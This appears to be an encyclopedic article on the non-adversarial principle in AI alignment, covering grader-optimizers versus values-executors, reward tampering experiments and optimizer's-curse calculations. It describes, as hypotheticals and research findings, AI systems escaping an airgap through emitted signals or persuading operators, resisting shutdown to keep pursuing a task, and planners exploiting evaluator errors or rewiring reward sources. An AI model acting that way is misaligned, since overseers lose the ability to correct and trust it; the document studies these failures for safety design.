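# The non-adversarial principle in AI alignment: designing planners that do not search against their own evaluations

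## What the principle says and the terms it needs

The non-adversarial principle is a proposed design rule for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which says that an AI should not contain a computation that works to defeat what its designers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, stated the rule as a requirement that an AI should never be looking for a way around the people who run it. In 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), applied the rule to conflict inside a single system, where one part searches for plans and another part scores them. Turner's claim is different from Yudkowsky's, although they share a name and some of the reasoning.

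### An AI asked to make diamonds

Turner gives the example of designers who want an AI to make as many diamonds as it can. Before it acts, the AI considers several *plans*. A plan can be a sequence of actions or a finished answer. The *planner*, which Turner calls the actor, proposes plans and picks one. The *evaluator*, which Turner calls the grader, scores each plan, in this case by predicting how many diamonds it will yield. An evaluator can be, for example, a formula, a neural network that has learned to predict human ratings (a reward model), a simulated judge, or a person reading proposals.

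The *intended goal* is what the designers want achieved, as distinct from the score that stands for it. They want real diamonds, and presumably they want them without a ruined landscape. Write S(p) for the score of a plan p, and W(p) for its worth by the intended goal. The difference

S(p) − W(p)

is the plan's *upward error* whenever it is positive: the amount by which the evaluator scores the plan above its worth. The planner has only S to go on. If it had W, nobody would need an evaluator.

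Suppose the planner has come up with three plans. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Score | Worth | Upward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press graphite into diamond | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Reopen an old mine | 700 | 800 | none (the score is too low) |
| Grow a clear crystal that the evaluator miscounts as diamond | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

*Argmax* means choosing the plan with the highest score of those considered. A planner that uses argmax chooses the third plan, growing the crystal. That plan is an *adversarial input*, a plan that scores very high because it triggers an error in the evaluator. The word "adversarial" comes from computer security and from work on image classifiers, where an attacker deliberately alters the input. Here the planner reached the crystal without an attacker, by comparing scores.

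If the crystal is taken off the list, argmax picks the press, which really is the better of the other two plans. So the harm depends on which plans the planner considers, and how many. Turner describes less obvious cases than the crystal. An evaluator might predict the state of the world a hundred years from now and count the diamonds in it. It could then give its top score to a plan that amasses diamonds for that date and loses them the next day, or to a plan whose results it predicts badly. The longer the list of plans, the more likely it is that the winning plan won because the evaluator overrated it. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

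### Conflict between an AI and its operators

Yudkowsky states the rule in *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which he contributed many pages on alignment: "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work.) The entry has no date, but it is at least as old as *Niceness is the first line of defense*, a companion entry that refers readers to it and that Yudkowsky last edited in January 2017. The companion entry gives the rule's most direct application. It says that designers should first work as if there were no barriers around the AI, asking what sort of AI would not want to hurt them however much power it had, and only then add barriers as backstops.

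He also gives a second wording of the rule, based on a view he calls agents as searches. On this view, an AI consists of computations that search possible strategies for one with a certain result. For example, an AI told to put one strawberry on a plate searches the strategies it can imagine for one that does so. The rule then forbids running "a computation which is searching for ways to hurt us". This is stricter than a ban on harm, because an AI that searched for a way to hurt its operators and never found one would still have broken the rule.

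On Arbital, Yudkowsky explains why a search matters even if it fails, starting from the designers' responsibility for what the computer does. Every operation inside it follows from something they did, even when the AI rewrites its own code, since the old code produced the new. If they are running a computation that opposes them, they chose to run it, and he gives two reasons why that is a bad choice.

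An AI's search may find something its designers did not imagine. Suppose they try to keep an AI off the Internet with an airgap, leaving the machine physically unconnected. If the AI is looking for a way out, the designers are betting that it won't find one, but they can only assess the routes they have thought of. The AI might time its memory accesses so that the circuits emit a mobile-phone signal, or it might talk an operator into letting it out. Yudkowsky points out that even these examples understate the problem, because a human was able to think of them.

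His other reason is that a search that finds nothing wastes computing power. He compares this to a toaster with one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down again.

The first reason matters more, though how much more depends on the AI. It has almost no force when the search is so small that an engineer can list everything it might return, and it grows stronger as the search outgrows what the designers can foresee. The argument from waste applies to weak and strong systems alike, but alone it would not justify much, because engineers readily tolerate wasted computation that uses few resources. A fruitless search for ways to do harm is worth removing mainly because nobody can be sure it will keep failing.

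Developers may also be responsible for a computation without being able to leave it out. Someone who writes a program line by line can decline to write a harmful search, but developers of a neural network choose the data and the training procedure and can't pick the resulting computations one at a time. Yudkowsky sees a similar difficulty even for an AI designed entirely deliberately, because searches that people want tend to contain searches that they don't. An AI that looks for any way at all to fetch coffee will, if it is clever enough, also look for ways to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. He calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

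The idea is much older than the encyclopedia entry. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) discusses going beyond what he calls the adversarial attitude, the habit of worrying about an AI as one would about a person who might rebel. People with this habit add safeguard after safeguard against things that could only happen long after the AI had begun to go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he writes, using "Friendly" to mean an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them.

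Much of that passage concerns old stories about wishes. The possible interpretations of a wish can be pictured as a region of space, with those that fulfil both its letter and its spirit in the middle and those that fulfil only the letter round the edge. A resentful djinn pushes towards the edge on purpose, while a golem, the obedient clay servant of folklore, lands on a random bad interpretation because it does not understand what its master meant. Yet people who decide to cross a street never have to rule out paving it over. Yudkowsky infers that the trouble comes from imposing a wish on somebody else, not from the nature of minds. He wants programmers to seek "unity of will" with the AI by building into it whatever made them form the wish, instead of trying to word the wish without loopholes.

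The diamond planner chose the crystal because it selected plans by score, which took it to the edge of the region as reliably as malice would have. The planner was not malicious, and it need not have misunderstood anything.

Yudkowsky expects the objection that programmers who give up the adversarial attitude will be defenceless. He replies that a Friendly AI would agree that safeguards are needed, since a programming error or a bit flipped by radiation could turn it into something it would now regard as unfriendly. This reply applies only to an AI that already shares the programmers' aims. The later Arbital entry emphasises the computations that programmers set running more than the programmers' attitude, and one can at least look for computations in a design. Yudkowsky kept the older theme of shared thinking in *Generalized principle of cognitive alignment*, last edited in February 2017,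 where he suggests that designers ask how they themselves are thinking about a safety problem and whether the AI could think about it in a matching way. He offers this as a source of inspiration and concedes that it can look more complicated or more dangerous than simpler approaches.

### Conflict inside one system

Turner applied the toaster comparison to the planner and the evaluator. Suppose training has given the diamond AI's planner a single aim, a high score from its evaluator. (Turner calls such an agent a grader-optimizer.) This planner would choose the fake crystal over any honest plan because the fake scores higher. As the planner improves, it gets better at finding the evaluator's mistakes, so the designers have to keep making the evaluator harder to fool, while also supplying the resources for the search against it. They hope the evaluator will constrain the planner well enough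 for the whole system to produce diamonds, even though the planner has a different aim.

Turner makes the same complaint about argmax over all possible plans, because the search is too broad. It includes the adversarial plans, so the evaluator has to avoid overrating any of them. A person who planned this way would need to imagine the most effective manipulation anyone could aim at them, and all its variants, without being swayed by any. He thinks it far wiser not to consider these manipulations at all.

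Other researchers have described conflict between the parts of a system without taking up Turner's conclusion. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys what makes it hard to formalise good reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. One obstacle is that such an agent has parts that can work against each other, which traditional models of rational action leave out. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) is closer to engineering practice and asks when a main system will exploit a helper, such as a model that supplies its training signal. The risk rises if developers optimise the main system on the helper's output, or if the main system has gained situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. It falls if the main system's goal has little to do with that output, as when the helper is only a tool for inspecting the main system's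 internal workings. It also depends on how much computing power the main system can use to develop an exploit. Internal conflict therefore comes in degrees, which Turner's starker wording can hide. His complaint also differs in scope, because it concerns what the finished agent aims at, and a system can learn from a score without coming to aim at it.

An AI can satisfy either form of the principle and break the other. Suppose a diamond AI really does aim at diamonds and its evaluator makes no mistakes worth exploiting, so its planner and evaluator don't conflict. If the operators decide that they have enough diamonds and the AI starts looking for ways to keep the presses running, it still comes into conflict with them. Turner accepts this, and has said that an agent with bad values would kill people even if its planning were free of the fault he describes. The reverse can happen in a small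 program that suggests settings for a diamond press and prints them on a screen. Its planner may work against its evaluator by finding absurd settings that the evaluator overrates. But the program doesn't look for a way around the engineer, who will glance at the settings and throw them away.

Yudkowsky's two reasons also apply to Turner's case. Designers cannot list every plan that would fool an evaluator, any more than they can list every route to the Internet. The toaster comparison arguably suits a planner and an evaluator better than it suits an AI and its operators, since the planner and evaluator are parts of one machine. Evidence for one claim carries over less well to the other. An experiment in which a planner finds the errors of a reward model does not establish that an AI would resist its operators. An AI that slips past a restriction also does not prove that its planner was exploiting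 its evaluator, because it may have been pursuing a goal that the evaluator scored correctly. The two claims are closest when the evaluator is a human operator or a simulation of one, because a plan that triggers an error in that evaluator may work by deceiving or manipulating a person.

### What a designer has to decide

Anyone who has to design a planner, or to judge one that somebody else has designed, faces these questions, roughly in this order:

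1. Does the design search against its own evaluator at all? Plenty of systems contain an evaluator without making a high score their aim.
2. If it does, how much upward error will a search of a given size select?
3. How large is the effect in systems that actually search, where the assumptions behind the calculation may fail?
4. Would a better evaluator solve the problem, or will a strong enough planner always find some plan that fools it?
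5. How strongly should the planner select? Taking the single highest score is one option among several.
6. Can the agent's own goal direct which plans it considers, so that it does not go looking for the misleading ones?
7. How can developers train an agent towards the goal, when training itself relies on scores, without producing an agent that pursues the scores?
8. Which safeguards should stand behind all this in case it fails, and how can designers choose ones that the agent has no reason to fight?

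## Telling whether a design searches against its own evaluation

Almost every planner contains some kind of evaluator, so finding one in a design reveals very little about whether the planner searches against it. The designer has to check how the planner uses the score. A *grader-optimizer* aims for a high score, while a *values-executor* aims for something else, such as making diamonds, and uses the score only to find plans that will achieve it.

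We can tell whether a design is a grader-optimizer or a values-executor by asking what the agent would do with a plan that it knows would produce no diamonds but would get a very high score from its evaluator. A grader-optimizer would carry out the plan, while a values-executor would reject it and have some reason to find out why the evaluator's score was so wrong.

The breadth of the search needs a separate check, because a planner that takes the argmax over all possible plans will find the ones that fool its evaluator even if it isn't looking for them.

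### The parable of the two children

Turner explains the difference with a parable about a boy who has been misbehaving at school. His mother wants him to take his education seriously, and Turner gives her two unrealistic options. She can make him care very strongly about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, in which case Turner calls him "evaluation-child". Or she can make him care about actually working hard and behaving well, in which case he is "value-child".

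Each boy chooses a plan every day. Evaluation-child runs his plans through a mental model of his mother. The model predicts the consequences of each plan, scores them separately for hard work and good behaviour, and adds the two scores. He chooses the plan with the highest total. Value-child predicts what a plan would lead to and drops it if it would have him slacking.

At first both boys study and both mothers relax. Then evaluation-child gets a little smarter and learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans slightly higher if they involve being near the teacher. So he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. Value-child could learn the same fact about his mother, but he would have no use for it.

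When the boys are much smarter, evaluation-child writes out his mother's way of judging plans as if it were a computer program and looks for its flaws. He finds that drawing certain runes on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes this model of her judgment return ten million, while an honest day at school gets eight or nine. Once he is superintelligent, he can recite an argument so persuasive that the model returns the largest number it can hold, and his behaviour no longer has anything to do with school. Value-child, who is just as clever, uses some of his intelligence to keep his values, because a lazier future self would do less work. Turner accepts that value-child may go wrong in some other way, and claims only that he has no reason to look for the blackboard trick.

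Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. A correspondent suggested to Turner that the boy might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would help him concentrate in class, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen and that it would be an upward error. But value-child makes this error by accident while looking for ways to work harder, whereas evaluation-child looks for errors on purpose because they give him the highest scores.

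The parable also shows why early good behaviour is weak evidence. A mother who watched her son only during the first weeks could not tell which boy she had. One participant in the online discussion of Turner's argument made the same point with CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent that reliably reaches the coin may have learned to go to the coin or to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin happened to be. Moving the coin shows which it learned. The equivalent test for a planner is a situation in which the highest-scoring plan is not the one that best serves the goal, and the planner is capable of noticing this.

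### Designs that the test does not condemn

Training an agent with an evaluator does not necessarily produce a grader-optimizer. Suppose developers watch an agent move around a room and give it a reward of +1 whenever it touches a diamond. The reward adjusts the network so that whatever computation led to the diamond is more likely to run again, but the resulting agent need not think about rewards. Similarly, when people judge a simulated robot's attempts at a backflip, the trained network may simply encode how to do one. Whether training produces the goal developers intended is a separate problem.

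The test also applies when the evaluator does not physically exist, so it does not depend on interference with a physical device that gives out rewards. Designers could ask an AI for the plan that Albert Einstein would rate most highly if he thought about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so the AI cannot bribe or drug him, but its plan could still exploit mistakes he would have made in rating it.

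Choosing the best of a few ideas does not violate the non-adversarial principle. If Turner thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun, he is not a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would evaluate as the most fun.

Readers often took Turner to be attacking any use of an evaluator. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motivation, was one of them, but he suspected that Turner's real target was a simple, unchanging evaluator that faces an enormous range of plans. After the two talked, Turner added a clarification on 26 December 2022 that his criticism applies only when the evaluator's output is the main or only quantity the planner is optimizing.

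The word "main" leaves it unclear how to classify a planner that has a concern besides the score, such as one that pushes the score as high as it can while keeping its energy use under a fixed limit. Such a design belongs with the grader-optimizers, because the limit rules out only plans that use too much energy, and the planner is free to exploit the evaluator with any other plan.

### Scoring the future with the present evaluator

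A design can stop an agent from tampering with its evaluator without solving Turner's problem. An agent might learn to predict and maximise the rewards sent by a box that contains its evaluator. If it finds out that it can rewire the box to send higher rewards, it will. Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, described a remedy called an *observation-utility maximizer*. This agent scores each possible future using the box as it is now, rather than predicting what the box will output later. A future with a rewired box and no diamonds gets a low score, because the present box still counts diamonds.

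*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, tests a closely related design on a small grid of rocks and diamonds. Words on the grid determine which of the two earns a reward, and the agent can push the words around. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks. A standard reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from the rewards it receives, quickly discovered that it could earn more by pushing the reward word and collecting rocks. The alternative agent judged its options by the reward description in force when it chose. It left the word alone and collected diamonds, so it earned less reward but did the user's task much better. This agent would also score higher if that description were different, but its actions can't change which description is in force when it chooses.

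Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a reward function that its designers specified badly. The description on their grid was correct to begin with, so the agent had no error to exploit. If the same agent used the evaluator from the diamond example, which wrongly counts a clear crystal as diamond, it would grow the crystal and never touch the evaluator. Evaluation-child is in the same position. He scores possible futures with his present model of his mother, and he has no need to alter her or the model.

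### Applying the test

AIXI is a theoretical agent that no real computer could run in full. It considers every sequence of actions, predicts the reward from each, and takes the one with the highest expected reward. It fails on both counts, since reward is its only aim and it rules out no plan in advance. Turner uses it as a prime example of brute-force search. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has debated these ideas with Turner at length, counts it as a grader-optimizer because its reward comes from outside the agent.

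A person choosing between a hike, a film and a visit to relatives is clearly not searching against their own evaluation. A commenter asked Turner whether that would still be true of someone who searched very widely, since a wide search is more likely to find both brilliant ideas and ideas that only seem brilliant. Turner thought it would, because this person would not strongly want to find the highest-rated plan of all, except perhaps out of curiosity, while a grader-optimizer would want exactly that. The wide search is still riskier than the narrow one, so a designer who has established what a planner wants must also consider how widely it searches.

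Turner also describes a man who fails. Bill wants to believe that he has acquired real diamonds, and he doesn't care how he comes to believe it. He studies psychology and neuroscience to delude himself better.

It is harder to classify a language-model system that writes a hundred answers to a question, scores each one with a reward model and returns the top one. The selection step selects only for a high score, so if the reward model mistakenly scores an empty answer highest, the system returns it. But the language model may not have been optimizing for the reward model's score when it wrote the answers. In that case, the system finds only the errors that turn up by chance, and Turner's definition fits the selection step but not the language model. Both facts are worth recording because a small change to the design can alter the second. If developers show the language model its scores and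 ask for a higher one, or if they have trained it to score higher on the same reward model, it may start to search for the errors too.

Some planners also fail the test but do no harm. Someone gave Turner the example of an evaluator that assigns 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exactly specified way, and 0 to every other plan. Argmax returns the gum-chewing plan. Turner accepted the example. The designers have written the plan they want into the evaluator, so it makes no judgements that a bad plan could exploit. He guessed that, in general, nobody knows how to design an argmax agent that searches over real-world plans and picks one that its designers could not have specified themselves and that also does what they want. He thinks this holds even for a task as simple as picking five flowers.

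The exception is therefore not much use to anyone who builds a planner to find plans they could not have written down. Turner makes a similar exception for an agent that chooses from a small set of actions according to what its overseer would approve. He expects adversarial inputs to cause this agent little trouble, but he does not expect the same if an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English.

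### Whether the agent is in conflict with itself

Turner's use of the non-adversarial principle depends on comparing a grader-optimizer to a toaster whose parts work against each other. Shah denies that a grader-optimizer, viewed alone, is like this. A high score is an error only by some standard, and the agent may not contain such a standard. If it cannot reflect on its evaluator, nothing inside it treats the fake crystal's score as a mistake, since it was optimizing for a high score. AIXI would not do better by its own standard if it stopped pursuing reward.

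Shah thinks a reflective agent will try to avoid whatever it would count as a mistake, just as a values-executor does. Bill might worry that if he put electrodes in his brain, the person who ended up believing in the diamonds would not really be him. He might then research consciousness at length before going ahead. An AI that truly wants diamonds has similar worries. Suppose it thinks of a process that saves energy but leaves impurities in the stones. Even a saving of 0.001% is large across its fleets of factories, so it has to work out whether the impure stones still count as diamonds. One could describe this as the AI searching for errors in its concept of diamond while defending the concept against that search.

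Turner replied that he had meant the whole system of people and AI, and that he stood by his claim about it. So the conflict he objects to arises only when the designers are counted as part of the system. He also gave up part of the argument from waste. Once someone has specified an evaluator, he said, whatever protection it has against exploitation is already built in, so evaluation-child and value-child should need about the same computing power. The extra work falls to the designer, who has to prepare the evaluator for plans that a different design would never have given it to evaluate.

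Another participant, who defended Turner's position, argued that if training produced exactly the agent the designers intended, they should expect a grader-optimizer to have one program inspecting another for ways to crash it or run code inside it. They should not expect this of a values-executor, because a single component is pursuing a single objective and trying not to interfere with itself.

Shah replied that this comparison is unfair. If everything goes according to plan, the evaluator has no errors to exploit and the grader-optimizer is harmless. If designers may fail at building the evaluator, they may also fail at giving a values-executor the right goal, and it will then look for plans that score well by its own goal and badly by the designers'. The defender had argued that a values-executor has no incentive to widen the gap between its goal and what people want. Shah rewrote that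 argument with a grader-optimizer in place of the values-executor, and it was just as plausible. A grader-optimizer does not prefer a fake diamond to a real one with the same score, and it has no incentive to make its evaluator worse.

That is right about motive, since neither agent values error for its own sake. But a grader-optimizer that knows its evaluator's flaws has a reason to exploit them, because the highest scores tend to be where the flaws are, whereas an agent that wants diamonds has a reason to correct for them. The designers of a grader-optimizer must also give it an evaluator it cannot exploit, in addition to the intended aim. Shah accepts that this makes two requirements instead of one, but he doubts that the number matters much, because two small discrepancies can do less damage than one large one.

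Turner also allows that a values-executor can work against its own values. For example, an agent that values both luxury and helping people may want a golden laptop because it values luxury, but justify buying one on the grounds that the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help people. The agent has shaped this plan to appeal to its value of helping others. In people, this is called motivated reasoning. Turner guesses that it will disappear in agents clever enough to reach a compromise among their values.

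### Using a judgement and aiming at it

Shah also asked how anyone would recognise a values-executor in code. Turner had sketched one that repeatedly proposes changes to a plan and keeps those that increase the number of diamonds it predicts. Shah thought this looked like ordinary optimisation of an evaluator's output. Turner answered that his planner uses its model of the world to predict how many diamonds a plan will produce, while a grader-optimizer predicts what the diamond evaluator will output. He added that the two would generate different plans. An agent rewarded in training for high evaluator outputs would have learned tricks for getting them, so it would readily propose studying how the evaluator works.

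Shah was not convinced, because both planners choose using the output of some predictive model, and either could do well if that model were good at detecting tricks. Turner tried several times to give a general definition, but he admitted that none of his attempts was sufficient and that he was still somewhat confused about exactly how to draw the distinction.

Byrnes's version is clearer because it separates two claims that he thinks Turner's wording conflates. The first is that one part of an AI lists plans and another part grades them. In people, the grade is roughly the feeling that something is a good idea. Byrnes finds it nearly true by definition that people choose by this feeling, since this just means that they do what they feel motivated to do. The second claim is that the agent's model of the world includes its own evaluator, and that the agent favours plans in which this modelled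 evaluator gives a high output. This describes a hedonist who works out how to feel very good about his own thoughts, and many people are not like that. Byrnes sees reasons why powerful reinforcement learning could turn an ordinary agent into a hedonist, though he does not think it must. Turner replied that he had kept expecting to disagree but found no disagreement, since he had never objected to an AI that merely grades its plans.

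According to Byrnes, a designer should ask whether the agent's goal refers to the diamonds or the evaluator in its world model. This question is easier to apply than Turner's wording, at least to an agent that has a world model. The small program that suggests settings for a diamond press has none, but it will still return absurd settings if it compares enough of them.

Byrnes thinks the designer still has a problem even when the goal is in the right place. An AI that wants diamonds wants whatever it understands diamonds to be, which may differ from what the designer means. If it then fills a warehouse with something that only it would call diamond, the designer will see an exploited loophole, much as with a grader-optimizer. He says the conflict still exists, but outside the AI's own planning.

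So Turner's distinction holds as a claim about what an agent looks for. An agent that can model its evaluator and wants a high output from it has a reason to look for the evaluator's errors, while an agent that wants diamonds comes across those errors by accident. Shah's objection refutes the stronger claim that a grader-optimizer works against itself. The distinction also doesn't settle how much harm such accidents do, because a planner with excellent aims that compares a million plans may still choose a badly overrated one.

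## Calculating how much evaluator error a search selects

The optimizer's curse is the overrating of the winning plan, which happens even if the evaluator is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A designer who knows roughly how large the evaluator's errors are and how many plans the search compares can estimate how overrated the winner will be.

### Why unbiased scores overrate the winner

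An evaluator is unbiased if its errors average zero for every plan. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, an analyst compares three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which favors positive errors, so the chosen option's estimate averages 0.85. Because that option is worth zero, the average disappointment is also 0.85. With ten options, it rises to 1.54.

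Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints these examples and gives a short general proof. Call the winning plan w and the truly best plan b. The winner scores at least as high as b and is worth at most as much as b, so

score(w) − worth(w) ≥ score(b) − worth(b).

The right-hand side averages zero because the evaluator is unbiased and the scores have no influence on which plan is truly best. So the left-hand side, the winner's error, averages zero or more. The proof works for any shape of error distribution, and the errors need not be independent.

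The curse weakens when the options differ a lot. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the right one 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. (The original paper printed 0.22 because of a simulation mistake, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) The curse also weakens when errors rise and fall together. An evaluator that underestimates the price of electricity will overrate every diamond press by a similar amount, so no press gains an advantage over the others.

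### Ten plans, a thousand plans, a million plans

Write a plan's score as

S = V + E

where V is its true value (its worth by the intended goal, measured from the average plan) and E is the evaluator's error. Suppose that V and E are independent normal variables with mean 0, and that V has standard deviation 1. A plan with V = 2 is then two standard deviations better than the average plan. The planner draws n plans independently from its base distribution, the spread of plans it would propose before any selection by score, and picks the one with the highest S.

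The first of the calculation's three steps is to find the spread of the scores. Variances of independent variables add, so if E has standard deviation σ, the variance of S is 1 + σ². For σ = 1, the standard deviation of S is √2, about 1.41. For σ = 2, it is √5, about 2.24.

The next step is to calculate how far above the mean the winning plan scores. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 4.86 for 1,000,000. So the best of 1,000 plans scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 when σ = 1, and about 3.24 × 2.24 = 7.2 when σ = 2.

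Finally, split the score into value and error. When σ = 1 the two have the same distribution, so neither is likelier to have produced a high total, and each supplies half on average. For other values of σ, subtract some multiple c of the score from V, choosing c so that the remainder V − cS is uncorrelated with S. That requires

c = Cov(V, S) / Var(S) = Var(V) / Var(S) = 1 / (1 + σ²).

Because V and S are jointly normal, a remainder uncorrelated with S is also independent of it, so it averages zero however high the score is. The winner's average value is therefore c times its average score. Value's share of the winning score equals its share of the variance, which is a half when σ = 1 and a fifth when σ = 2. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) uses the same formula.

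| Plans compared | σ | Winner's score | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 8.7 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up imperfectly.)

With a perfect evaluator, the best of 1,000 plans would be worth 3.2 on average. An error as large as the spread of value (σ = 1) lowers this by 0.9, and an error twice as large (σ = 2) lowers it by 1.8. More search still helps in every case, but value rises less than the score. When σ = 2, going from a thousand plans to a million raises the winning score by 3.6 and its value by only 0.7. A designer may do better to improve the evaluator, since comparing ten plans with σ = 1 gets a value of 1.1, while comparing a thousand with σ = 2 gets only 1.4.

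### Measuring how hard the search selects

The number of plans is an awkward measure of selection, because it applies only to searches that draw a list and take the best. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can compare any two distributions. For a selected distribution P and a base distribution Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) over plans drawn from P, or roughly how much likelier selection has made the plans it favours. For the best of n it equals

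log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, and its unit is the nat. To derive it, let u be the fraction of the base distribution that a plan outscores. For a random plan, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The winner beats n − 1 rivals, so its u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula. If plans can tie, the formula is an upper limit.

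Choosing the best of 10 plans applies 1.4 nats of selection, the best of 1,000 applies 5.9 and the best of 1,000,000 applies 12.8. Doubling a long list adds only about 0.7 nats. The measure depends only on how the plans rank, so it doesn't show how good the winner is. A search of 1,000 plans applies 5.9 nats whether σ is 1 or 2, but the winner's value is 2.3 when σ is 1 and 1.4 when σ is 2. This limits what a designer can achieve by penalising selection strength.

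### Errors with heavier tails than value

The example assumes normally distributed errors, which make the problem unusually mild. The tail of a distribution is the part far from the middle, and in a normal distribution it thins out very fast. Fewer than 1% of the draws at least four standard deviations above the mean also reach five. A *heavy* tail thins out more slowly than any exponential curve, so extreme errors are still rare, but less rare than in a normal distribution.

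Thomas and Kwa explain why the shape of the tails matters. With normal tails, each further unit of value or error is much rarer than the last, so a very high score most likely comes from a moderate amount of both. When both tails are heavy, each further unit adds less rarity than the one before, so a very high score most likely comes almost entirely from one of them. If error has the heavier tail, a very high score consists almost entirely of error.

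Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into a theorem. They consider all the plans that score at least t, and ask what happens to their average value as t rises. It falls back to the average of the base distribution if four conditions hold:

- V and E are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- E is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a very large number about twice as often as a single error does, because one of the two nearly always supplies the whole excess.
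- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of E. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ·P(V > t) / P(E > t) goes to zero as t grows.

The same limit applies to the best of n, because it is equivalent to a mixture of such thresholds that rise as n grows. Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If V and E are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) goes to zero as t grows, then the average value rises without bound. Normal errors meet the condition on E, which is why every increase in search in the table above raised the average value.

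A standard heavy-tailed example keeps V as it was and gives E a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The chance that the error exceeds a large value t falls roughly as 1/t³. E then has a standard deviation of 1.73, so a fair comparison uses normal errors with the same standard deviation.

| Plans compared | Score, normal errors | Value | Score, heavy-tailed errors | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
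| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 140 | 0.03 |

On a list of ten plans, the two evaluators are almost impossible to tell apart. With heavy-tailed errors, the winner's value peaks at about 0.9 when the list has 20 or 30 plans, then declines. A developer who tested both evaluators only on short lists would have little warning that one of them would select worse plans as the search was scaled up.

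Kwa and colleagues call the limiting case catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reader of the earlier post by Thomas and Kwa thought "catastrophic" too strong, since the result is only as bad as not selecting at all. Thomas and Kwa replied that the name alluded to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses one skill while it learns another. They added that independence rules out anything worse than the average, and that for a very capable system a random plan might be dreadful.

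These calculations model *regressional Goodhart*, the loss that comes from selecting on a measure that equals the goal plus noise. To apply them, a designer needs to know the tail of the error distribution, and ordinary accuracy figures contain little information about it. Experiments on real reward models are a separate case because the errors there may depend on the true value.

### Correcting the winning score

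Smith and Winkler propose correcting the scores with Bayes' rule. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution for how good plans of this kind usually are, and combines it with each noisy score to get an estimate between the score and the prior average. In the normal example, this means multiplying every score by 1/(1 + σ²), so a winning score of 4.6 shrinks to 2.3 when σ = 1. If the prior and the error distribution are right, the winning plan is on average no worse than its corrected estimate.

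When the evaluator is equally reliable on all plans, shrinking the scores changes the value the designer expects but preserves their order, so the same plan wins. When reliability varies between plans, shrinking can change the choice. Suppose a familiar diamond press scores 3 with σ = 1, and an exotic process scores 6 with σ = 3. The corrected estimates are 3/2 = 1.5 and 6/10 = 0.6, so the press wins.

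Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives a starker example of unequal reliability. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent estimates their values with a standard deviation of $2. Five others would lose $20 each, and the agent estimates those with a standard deviation of $100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the losing actions about nine times in ten. When errors are unequal, a search therefore tends to select the plans whose estimates are least reliable.

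With heavy-tailed errors, the Bayesian correction can reverse the ranking of plans. In the Student's t example, a plan that scores 3 is worth 1.0 on average, one that scores 6 is worth 0.7, and one that scores 10 is worth 0.4. The collapse in the table happens because the agent takes high scores at face value. An agent that knew about this reversal would pass over the plan that scored 14 and take one that scored between 3 and 4.

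Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get these distributions. One answer is to estimate them from the scores themselves, using a hierarchical model. If scores have a variance of 5 and repeated tests put the error variance at 4, then value must have a variance of 1. Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, and so did another paper a year later, as one of its authors recalls in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). This method works better in the middle of the distribution than in the tail, which has few examples, but the correction for the winner depends on the tail.

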